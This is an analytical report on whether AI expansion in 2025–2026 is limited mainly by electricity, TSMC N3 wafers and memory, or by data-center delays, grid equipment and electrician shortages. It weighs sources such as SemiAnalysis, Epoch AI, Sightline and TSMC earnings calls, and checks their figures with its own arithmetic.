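Many AI companies would accept losing 22 hours a year, which leaves a site running 99.75 percent of the time. The lowest grade of commercial data center is expected to run 99.671 percent of the time, or all but 29 hours a year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*. Batteries could cover some of the lost hours. A 1-gigawatt campus would need 2 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through a two-hour cut. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, they would cost $400 million, far less than an off-grid power plant.

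Persuading utilities is harder. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that they still plan for the worst case, in which a data center draws its full power when everyone else does too. A utility can't plan for less unless it is sure the customer will cut back. Texas has created a category for such customers, with rules that took effect in July 2026. A flexible data center can connect at its full size, and the grid operator can order it to reduce its demand whenever transmission lines are full. Ontiveros and colleagues think such flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but doubt it will spread quickly, because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. A national estimate like Duke's also doesn't show whether the lines near a particular site have spare capacity.

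### Epoch AI's later view

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that power would limit the largest training runs before chips did. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* later considered a hypothetical US government project that pooled the country's computing resources, and concluded that power would not limit it more than chips for a while. In December 2025, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain published the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes their thesis as saying that power is less of a bottleneck than readers think.

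The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 report had already said that power might be easier to expand than chip production. The capacity it projected for 2030 arrived early, which supports the later view over any period long enough to order and install generators. Power can still limit growth within a single year, as the idle chips Nadella described suggest.

On-site plants account for little of the growth so far. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for generators at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone. If every site set aside as much capacity for cooling and spares as Shackelford County and Project Jupiter do, those generators could run 40 to 46 GW of servers. But on-site plants were due to run only about 3 GW of servers by the end of 2026. Even if all 3 GW had started that year, they would be 15 percent of the 20 GW of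 servers that Patel expected the country to add, so most of the new servers still depended on the grid.

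## 2026: the shortage returns to wafers and memory

In January 2026 a Citigroup analyst asked TSMC how it accounted for data centers' electricity supply when planning its own capacity. C. C. Wei, the chief executive, said he had put the same question to a cloud company that buys chips from TSMC's customers. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the cloud company replied that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that Wei should ignore everything else until he had solved that. Wei added that TSMC had looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far.

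This was one buyer's answer, relayed by its supplier. ChatGPT did not exist five or six years earlier, so the buyer can't have planned for AI on today's scale and more likely reserved land and grid connections for ordinary cloud growth. Only months before Wei spoke, Microsoft had GPUs it could not install. The largest cloud companies are the buyers most likely to have power, because they reserved it before requests surged. Wei's account is decent evidence that at least one of them was waiting for chips, but we can't infer much from it about developers who first asked for power in 2024 or 2025.

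### Two years of flat investment

TSMC's spending on factories and equipment fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while demand for AI chips was taking off. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* attributes the shortage to those two years of lower spending, though it did no harm in 2023, when wafer lines stood idle. Spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and in January TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. TSMC CEO C.C. Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029.

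TSMC had reasons to expand cautiously. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are for factories and equipment, and they don't fall when orders do. Wei told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution moves the risk to its customers, who lose sales when they can't get chips, and that only competition from Intel or Samsung would make TSMC build faster. But Wei estimates that a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new advanced process and another one to two years to reach high volumes, so a company that switched to Intel or Samsung in early 2026 would get its chips in quantity between 2029 and 2031.

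### Every major AI chip moves to the same process

N3 wafers, made with TSMC's family of 3-nanometer processes, are the scarcest in 2026, according to the March analysis by Chiam and colleagues. N3 went into production for customers in 2023, and until 2026 it was used mainly for chips in phones and PCs from companies such as Apple. Several companies' AI chips then moved to N3 at almost the same time. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, which uses a version of the 5-nanometer process, to its next generation, Rubin, on N3. Google's in-house AI chips, called TPUs, use N3 from their seventh version on. Amazon's Trainium3 and the latest AI chips from AMD and Meta use it too.

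A Rubin server rack also needs N3 for its ordinary processors, the switches that connect its GPUs and the chips that drive optical cables. Some memory also depends on N3. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that in April TSMC was increasing N3 production for products including the control dies at the bottom of HBM stacks.

Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. That shift would give AI over 40 percent more N3 wafers even if total N3 output stayed flat. A shift that large can't be repeated, because taking the remaining 14 percent from phones and PCs would add only 16 percent to AI's supply. Later growth has to come from new factories or from the 2-nanometer process that follows N3.

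TSMC can't expand N3 quickly because it has run out of clean-room space, the dust-free halls that house its machines, and has to build more before it can install equipment. In the meantime, it is moving some production steps to other factories and converting 5-nanometer equipment to N3. Chiam and colleagues didn't expect TSMC to meet demand in full for two years, and they expected its N3 lines to run at more than 100 percent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

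These measures seem to have helped a lot. N3 brought in 28 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, gives the share as 33 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, TSMC's total quarterly revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same part of total revenue in both quarters, N3 sales grew by about 60 percent in nine months, though higher prices may explain some of that. By October, TSMC had also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from close to 30 percent to about 44 percent. So N3 was short, but TSMC had more room to increase supply than the lack of clean rooms suggests.

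Packaging was the limit in 2023 but has since become less of a problem. TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without wafers would sit idle. Customers also have alternatives, with Nvidia using the packaging company Amkor for H200s meant for China, and Google and Amazon using Intel's packaging method for some of their chips. However, an analyst on the October call still named packaging as a possible constraint, along with HBM and the lasers used in networks.

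### Who got the wafers

Patel says Nvidia signed non-cancellable orders, and may have paid deposits, well before Google or Amazon did. The host of his interview cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia will have around 70 percent of N3 capacity in 2027. If AI as a whole gets 86 percent, that would leave about 16 percent for other companies' AI chips.

Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks, largely because Anthropic wanted the chips. By the time Google asked for still more, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Patel says Google has to install many Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centers. Google's sites were therefore ready before the chips it preferred, but since it could fill them with GPUs, this is better evidence of a shortage of N3 wafers for TPUs than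 of empty data centers.

### Moving wafers from phones to AI

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use wafers that would otherwise go to phone chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculate the gain if some of them went to AI chips instead. The last column below converts those wafers to gigawatts using Patel's figure of about 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin servers.

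| Phone wafers moved to AI | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra seventh-version TPUs | Rubin servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 GW |
| 25 percent | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2 GW |

Dividing the 2 GW by the number of GPUs gives a way to check the two figures against each other:

2 GW ÷ 0.7 million ≈ 2.8 kilowatts per GPU

That is twice the 1.4 kilowatts of an H100, which is reasonable because Rubin has two large processor dies instead of one. If Patel's gigawatt includes cooling and losses, the servers account for 2.2 to 2.4 kilowatts per chip, which is also plausible. But Patel runs SemiAnalysis, so this check shows only that the firm's numbers are consistent with one another.

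SemiAnalysis's figures imply only 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, which seems low because a wafer has room for about 60 dies as large as the H100's, enough for 30 two-die GPUs. Some dies fail, and the other N3 chips in a Rubin rack use part of the wafers, but these may not account for all of the difference. If SemiAnalysis has overestimated the wafers each GPU needs, moving phone wafers to GPUs would help more than the table shows.

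The same figures give a rough estimate of the AI capacity N3 supports. Phones and ordinary processors share the 40 percent of output that AI doesn't take, so TSMC must be making at least 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026, of which AI gets about 650,000. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for 12 GW of servers worldwide. Blackwell chips add to this capacity because they don't use N3, and Nvidia was still due to ship more of them than Rubin chips in 2026. An extra 2 GW is small compared with these totals, so it would help but would not end the shortage.

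Moving a quarter of the phone wafers is also an extreme case. In March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by a low double-digit percentage because memory had become expensive. Cutting phone makers' wafers by 10 percent would free enough for 0.8 GW. Even that may be more than phone makers give up, since N3 goes into expensive phones. Wei said in January that buyers of these phones care less about the price of memory and that his customers had not changed their plans.

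### Memory needs even more wafers

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin servers takes about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which is three times the number of N3 wafers it takes. HBM accounts for much of the DRAM total because it consists of stacked DRAM dies and takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. That multiple is rising toward four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

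HBM needs the extra area for several reasons. An HBM die exchanges data over far more connections than an ordinary memory die, and the copper columns running through it and their supporting circuits take up space that could have held memory. More of the output also fails, because a stack works only if every layer does. If each layer succeeds 98 percent of the time, a stack of eight works 85 percent of the time and a stack of twelve only 78 percent. Trainium3 and one of Google's next TPUs are moving from eight layers to twelve. Nvidia also wants each connection in HBM4 to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and manufacturers struggle to make enough stacks that can. For example, if an HBM die needs twice the area for the same capacity, and failures that ordinary DRAM avoids destroy a third of the output, each usable bit takes three times the area.

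AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each CPU in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation, and serves two GPUs. That is 768 gigabytes per GPU, alongside 288 gigabytes of HBM. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so those 288 gigabytes take up as much area as 864 to 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM therefore accounts for 40 to 47 percent of the wafer area used for a Rubin server's memory, and a shortage of it would delay AI servers too.

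If people buy fewer phones and PCs, memory makers can use the wafers for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 percent drop in consumer device sales would free 7 percent of the world's DRAM. In bits, that equals nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand, but the wafers would meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand if they were used to make HBM.

A smaller drop in consumer sales would still free enough wafer area for the 0.7 million Rubin GPUs in the phone example. Their memory would take the area of about 9 to 11 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, and a 10 percent drop would free about 11 billion. But Chiam and colleagues believe memory makers had already planned for a drop of 10 to 15 percent, so those wafers probably have buyers. The makers also have less reason than before to switch to HBM. Ordinary DRAM is now so expensive that its profit margins are close to or above those on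 HBM, and AI companies would have to pay more than their current contracts specify to get extra HBM.

Rising memory prices are fairly good evidence of a chip shortage. A lack of powered sites would leave server makers with more memory than they could use, which should push prices down. Instead, Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. Wei expected the number of phones and PCs sold to barely grow in 2026 because memory was so expensive.

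### Old chips that rent for more

Patel has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a rent of $2 in 2024. At a cost of $1.40 an hour, that raises the owner's margin from 60 cents to as much as $1 on a chip that is two years older. If Nvidia could make as many new chips as anyone wanted, Patel estimates that competition from better chips would lower the H100's rent to about $1 in 2026, with millions of Blackwell chips on the market, and to $0.70 once Rubin was as common.

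He attributes this to what the chip can earn. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 now produces more text, and the text is worth more. Competition would pass that gain on to customers if there were enough new chips, but when they are scarce, companies bid for the old ones. Chiam and colleagues also found that on-demand prices were rising for chips of the H100's generation. When SemiAnalysis asked every smaller cloud company it knew for a small cluster, none had one free.

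These prices come from a thin market. Patel did not say who the buyers were in the $2.40 contracts or how many chips the contracts covered. Most computing power is tied up in long contracts at older prices. At CoreWeave, over 98 percent of computing power is under contracts of more than three years. A few desperate buyers can push up the price of the small remainder without the average company paying much more.

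Rents alone also don't show which input is short, because an H100 rental includes the chip, the building and the electricity, and a shortage of any of them would raise the price. The length of the contracts is better evidence. Patel says each new generation is about three times as fast, which would make Rubin, two generations on, about nine times as fast as an H100. Rubin needs about twice as much power. An owner with plenty of new chips but little power would do better to replace the H100s than to rent them out until 2028 or 2029. Not every owner could do this, because racks of newer chips need liquid cooling that many older buildings lack. Still, a shortage of new chips explains long contracts for old ones better than a shortage of power does.

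Anthropic has paid these high prices. Patel said in March that it had committed to less computing power than OpenAI for fear of going bankrupt if its revenue disappointed, and that when revenue jumped instead, it had to find capacity at short notice, either from less established providers or by sharing revenue with the big clouds. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. This fits Patel's account, but Anthropic was renting servers that already had power, so its bills don't show whether chips or power were in short supply.

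### TSMC inspects data centers

By October, TSMC was no longer relying only on what cloud companies told it. On the October 15 call, Wei said the company had sent its own team to check construction progress and power supply at American data centers. According to 张's transcript, Wei said the feedback so far was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean news article on the same call, reports that TSMC reviews cloud companies' spending, construction, finances and power supply, and that its estimate of demand after this review still exceeded supply. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. Wei's prepared remarks in the transcript don't include this forecast, so it presumably came in an answer to an analyst. In those remarks, he did say that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027, but because of weak demand for consumer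 devices, which had become more expensive to make.

TSMC's review comes close to the comparison the minimum rule requires. If customers have power and buildings for more chips than TSMC can make, chips are the limit, even if many other projects are waiting for the grid. The review is therefore stronger evidence than the single answer Wei relayed in January. But he gave no number of sites or gigawatts in his remarks, and "well prepared" could mean anything from a finished building to a signed contract. The demand he described also extends beyond accelerators. According to 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026), TSMC said that demand for the CPUs AI agents use far exceeded what it could supply.

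The company's building plans are more specific. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, and for N3 it has broken with that habit:

| N3 factory | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

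These dates are consistent with tight supply in 2027. One of the factories opens in the second half of that year, and a new factory needs time to reach full output. TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, which should draw phone makers away from N3.

### Reasons to doubt a chip shortage

TSMC benefits when customers believe its capacity is scarce. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain took the October call as an assertion of bargaining power. TSMC also had another motive to emphasize scarcity that day, because shares in Asian chip companies were falling sharply over fears about AI spending. But TSMC would lose a great deal if it overestimated demand, since its 2026 budget had grown to between $60 billion and $64 billion and it had nearly 20 factories under construction. Telling customers that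 it can't supply them also gives them a reason to try Intel or Samsung.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to investors and the industry, and a dramatic shortage is good for its business. It has less obvious reason to name chips rather than power as the limit, because it sells data on both. In 2024, when chips were easier to get, it said data centers were the limit.

Excess orders are a more serious worry. Some companies ordered too many H100s in 2023, and buyers who expect rationing in 2027 have the same reason to over-order. Nvidia can't cancel its orders with TSMC, so ordering too much would be expensive for Nvidia, but its customers may still not have room for all the chips. TSMC would then see more demand than it could meet while power or buildings limited the number of servers running. TSMC's inspections are meant to catch this, but they would have to cover a large part of the market to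 do so.

In the autumn of 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts still saw more chips than places to put them, the opposite of what TSMC had found. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. A wafer that TSMC starts in October goes into a server the following year, so TSMC mainly needs to know about sites opening in 2027, while the bank's estimate of the power shortfall runs through 2028. The two may also cover different companies, since TSMC asks the large clouds, which reserved power early, while a national shortfall includes every developer still waiting for a connection.

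Even large cloud providers had data-center delays. In the same March interview in which he called chips the main bottleneck, Patel named Microsoft, Amazon and Google among those affected and said late data centers had kept some providers from delivering all the capacity they had promised.

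## 2026: late sites, scarce electrical equipment and scarce electricians

The most widely quoted estimate of data-center delays in 2026 came in February from the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due that year would be late. The firm compared 777 projects of more than 50 MW, announced worldwide since January 2024 and totaling 190 GW, with data on construction, permits and grid connections. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a large site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

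Sightline blamed the delays on shortages of power and equipment and on local opposition, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). A quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed where their power would come from. But Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that developers that had signed early contracts for power and equipment were still opening sites quickly. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record.

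Even if half of the 16 GW were late, the high end of Sightline's estimate of 30 to 50 percent, 8 GW would open on time, a third more than in 2025. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the count of 5 GW under construction. If every site takes at least a year to build, nothing that was still unstarted in February could open by December, and 69 percent of the capacity would be late. For only 30 to 50 percent to be late, either another 3 to 6 GW was already under construction that Sightline hadn't counted, or builders could work much faster than usual.

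Some lateness is normal. Historically, about 72 percent of data centers due within four quarters have opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs. Sightline found a similar pattern in 2025, when 26 percent of 110 projects were late. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Latitude Media that 2026 would probably be worse, because developers had planned the 2025 projects before labor and equipment became so scarce.

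### SemiAnalysis disputes the count

By June, news outlets had turned Sightline's estimate into a claim that half of American data centers were late or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had barely changed its forecast in six months. The forecast for the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent, and the forecast for rented data centers by less than 5 percent. The firm also estimated from satellite images that two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW.

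SemiAnalysis thinks most of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. Another developer planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in 2026, but some public trackers counted the full 1.2 GW.

Sightline also leaves out sites that developers announced before 2024. Many sites that opened in 2025 had secured their power by 2023, so developers had probably announced them too early for Sightline to count. This may help explain why Sightline counted 6 GW worldwide while S&P Global counted 13 GW in the United States alone, though S&P Global also included smaller sites and cryptocurrency mines.

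A stable forecast can still be wrong, but the two firms also measure lateness against different dates. Sightline uses the dates developers promised, while SemiAnalysis uses its own, more cautious schedules. Both could be right if developers miss many of their dates but about as much capacity opens as SemiAnalysis expected. SemiAnalysis's approach is more useful for finding the binding constraint, because we can learn little about how much the industry can build from a project without land, permits or equipment.

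Inexperience doesn't explain every delay. QTS, an established developer that publishes the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, although QTS had committed to opening it by the end of 2025.

Later estimates don't settle the argument. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same totals to another firm, Currence, so the article is not independent confirmation. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) relays a count of 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW announced for 2027. That is 29 percent, about the same share as for 2026, but the 2027 projects had up to a year longer to start. Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open in the next two years, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face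 mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, relays a Financial Times report that 47 large projects had fallen through by October and that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of planned sites feasible. High interest rates and nervous bond investors were among the causes, so shortages of power, equipment or labor don't explain all of these failures.

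### Permits, bans and moratoria

Local opposition has become a common reason for stopping a project. In the first quarter of 2026, it blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). In the second quarter, it affected 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). The climate company Relae, which counts only cancellations, found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Local governments refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

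Relae values the 16 projects at $64 billion. That equals about 1.7 GW if the figure includes servers, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, or about 5 GW if it covers only land, buildings and utility works, at $12 billion per gigawatt. Even 5 GW is small next to the 190 GW on Sightline's list. A canceled site also doesn't always reduce capacity, because large developers hold land in several places. Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers increasingly withdraw before a vote they expect to lose and apply again in a friendlier county.

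Opposition does more damage to a project that can't move to another site. Oracle told investors in June that Project Jupiter, its New Mexico campus, would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to be ready until 2029, because federal regulators have opened a full review of the blocked gas pipeline.

The argument that moratoria mostly cover places with little data-center construction is weaker now than when Knuhtsen and colleagues made it in June. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide ban in April, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there. But in the summer, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium, for up to a year, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. In November, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'*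 (2026).

The most important state is Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a statewide moratorium, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Texas has more than 300 data centers and about 100 more planned, and developers have favored it for its fast permits. They would find a moratorium there much harder to avoid than one in Maine.

### From the power line to the server

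Power reaches a large campus through high-voltage lines, often at more than 100,000 volts. In the site's substation, large power transformers lower the voltage to a level that cables can carry around the campus. Smaller distribution transformers next to the buildings lower it again to a few hundred volts. Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers between these stages, sends power to each part of the site and disconnects a faulty circuit before the fault can damage anything else. A site with its own power plant often also needs step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of the generators' output.

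If the grid fails, batteries run the servers for a few minutes while backup generators, usually diesel, start up. Almost all the energy the servers take in turns into heat, which cooling units have to remove. In many designs, chillers on the roof or beside the building cool water, which carries heat away from the servers.

A site can open without backup generators, as Meta's approach shows, but not without its other equipment. At the cloud company Nebius's New Jersey campus, the developer, DataOne, had promised the first 50 MW in four months and 100 MW by the end of 2025, but late deliveries from suppliers set the project back two months. The building went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling systems took far longer. In mid-December, only about 25 MW was running, and workers were still installing half of the chillers for the first 50 MW. SemiAnalysis also inferred from missing chillers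 that Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, would be late.

### Waits and prices for equipment

Large transformers have the longest waits. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average wait for a transformer at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Its *Making the connection* (2025) gives mid-2025 waits of 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 for step-up transformers and 44 for switchgear. Some buyers wait longer. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, and in November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported that orders could take more than three years.

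Smaller equipment is easier to get. Waits for distribution transformers peaked at more than 100 weeks in 2023, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin, but have since fallen. Power Peak Digest puts the wait for standard medium-voltage switchgear at 24 to 32 weeks. The table also includes prices from Power Magazine and a recent wait time for step-up transformers from Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

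| Equipment | Earlier wait | Latest wait | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 50 weeks in 2021, 120 in 2024 (all transformers) | 128 weeks in mid-2025; over three years for some orders in November 2026 | Up 77 percent since 2019 |
| Step-up transformers | None given | 143 weeks in mid-2025; over three years in August 2026 | None given |
| Distribution transformers | Over 100 weeks in 2023 | Shorter than in 2023 | Small units up 80 percent since 2019, to over $4,500 |
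| Switchgear | None given | 44 weeks in mid-2025; 24 to 32 for standard medium-voltage systems | Up 45 to 50 percent since 2020 |

These waits explain why early contracts mattered so much in Sightline's study. A developer that ordered a power transformer the day it broke ground and finished the building in 12 to 18 months would then wait another 11 to 17 months for the transformer. Hyperscalers avoid this by ordering while still planning a site. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) says developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer.

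Transformer manufacturers can't expand quickly. They build each large transformer for a particular project and test it individually, so they can't mass-produce them, according to CWIEME Berlin. One missing part can also delay a transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for certain bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer. A new factory takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced one in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

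Manufacturers also profit from the scarcity. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that their margins on power transformers had risen fourfold. Higher margins give them a reason to expand, but they may be as cautious about it as turbine makers have been.

It's not clear how severe the shortage is. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. If manufacturers filled only 70 of every 100 orders for a year, the remaining 30 would take them about 22 more weeks. But the average wait rose by only about 8 weeks from 2024 to mid-2025, and it fell by 10 weeks in the last quarter of that period. Either the shortfall was smaller than 30 percent or many buyers put off their orders. Power Peak Digest reported that prices of transformers and switchgear rose only 1 to 3 percent during 2025, which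 is another sign that the shortage had stopped getting worse.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect the shortage of grid equipment to worsen again. They found that supplies of transformers and other equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption could raise the transformer shortfall to 25 percent (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

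When electrical equipment is scarce, other buyers may go without before data centers do. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, says utilities have to outbid data-center developers who can pay extra for speed. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue. Some also buy from China, and SemiAnalysis thinks xAI uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. The equipment maker Hubbell said in October that data centers' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Some of those purchases may be for later delivery, but such fast growth suggests that there is no fixed limit on what data centers can buy.

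The shortage can still delay data centers indirectly, because a utility that can't get a transformer for its own substation will connect the campus late. SemiAnalysis expects the next major shortage to be in one type of cooling equipment, which it names only to its clients.

### The trades a site needs

Building a large data center typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 workers at the peak, and up to 4,000 on the largest projects, according to ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Crews first level the ground, pour concrete, lay water pipes and put up the steel frame. Electricians then install switchgear, cables and wiring, while plumbers, pipefitters and air-conditioning technicians install the cooling. Finally, commissioning teams test all the systems together before any servers run.

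The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the electricians' union, says that 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget goes to electrical contractors, according to The Texas Tribune. Supervisors are even harder to find than electricians. ThinkSet lists site superintendents, commissioning managers and coordinators of mechanical, electrical and plumbing work among the hardest jobs to fill. These jobs take years of experience, so the number of qualified people grows slowly even if pay rises.

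### How many workers would 100 GW take?

It takes about 5,000 workers to build the 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, or roughly 4,200 per gigawatt. If developers built 100 GW at once with the same staffing, they would need:

5,000 ÷ 1.2 × 100 ≈ 417,000 workers

The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, so this looks close to impossible. But the calculation assumes that every site is at its peak at the same time, and it treats capacity under construction as if it were capacity added in a year. A fuller version is:

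workers needed = gigawatts opened per year × years to build × average workers per gigawatt

Patel expected the United States to add 20 GW of servers in 2026, which would need about 25 GW of facility power. The table starts from that figure, and its last column assumes that a site's average workforce is 60 percent of its peak.

| Opened per year | Time to build | Under construction at once | Workers if all sites are at their peak | Workers at average staffing |
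|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 1 year | 25 GW | 104,000 | 63,000 |
| 25 GW | 2 years | 50 GW | 208,000 | 125,000 |
| 25 GW | 3 years | 75 GW | 313,000 | 188,000 |
| 50 GW | 2 years | 100 GW | 417,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 GW | 2 years | 200 GW | 833,000 | 500,000 |

How build time affects the number of workers needed depends on why the build time changes. The table holds crew size constant, which is realistic if a site takes longer because workers are waiting for parts. In that case, late equipment worsens the labor shortage. If a developer instead finishes sooner by hiring a bigger crew, the total work stays about the same. At average staffing, two years of work in Abilene comes to 6,000 worker-years, or 5,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, opening 25 GW a year takes 125,000 workers regardless of build speed.

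If half of these workers are electricians, opening 25 GW a year takes about 63,000 electricians, or 8 percent of the national total, and opening 50 GW a year would take 16 percent. Half is probably too high, because electrical contractors' share of the budget also pays for materials. The industry could probably hire enough electricians for 50 GW a year over several years, but doubling construction in one year would mean finding another 63,000 at once, while about 20,000 leave the trade each year.

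### The 349,000 figure

News reports on data-center labor often quote a much larger number from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade group. In January, ABC estimated that American construction would need to attract 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. These figures cover all construction, including houses, roads and factories. Voltgrid News notes that most of the need in 2026 comes from retirements, so much of it would exist without any data centers.

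ABC assumes in its model that each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates about 3,450 jobs. At that rate, the $12 billion of land, buildings and utility works needed for a gigawatt of servers would require about 41,000 worker-years, more than six times the estimate based on the Abilene figures. The gap is probably because ABC's ratio covers all construction, whereas much of the money spent on data centers buys equipment. But if the Abilene headcount leaves out many workers, the table's numbers are too low.

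An average of about 481,000 construction workers were unemployed in 2025, according to ThinkSet. The industry as a whole therefore wasn't short of people, though few of the unemployed may have been electricians or lived near a new campus. ThinkSet also found that over 60 percent of data-center providers had trouble finding qualified candidates.

### Abilene loses its electricians

Scotty Wristen, who runs an electrical firm in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune in April that he had lost five workers to the data center. He paid $20 an hour, while the data center paid $35 plus overtime and daily allowances. A local homebuilder, Gene Lantrip, said his houses took two months longer to finish than before.

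In November, Wristen told CNBC that data centers paid at least three times what he could, and that he knew of a local company that had lost 42 people in one day. 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026), a Chinese report on the CNBC story, points out that the figure of 42 is one man's account of someone else's company. Overtime could explain the higher pay ratio even if hourly wages didn't rise between April and November. Someone who works 60 hours a week at $35 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, earns $2,450, just over three times the $800 that Wristen's workers earn in 40 hours.

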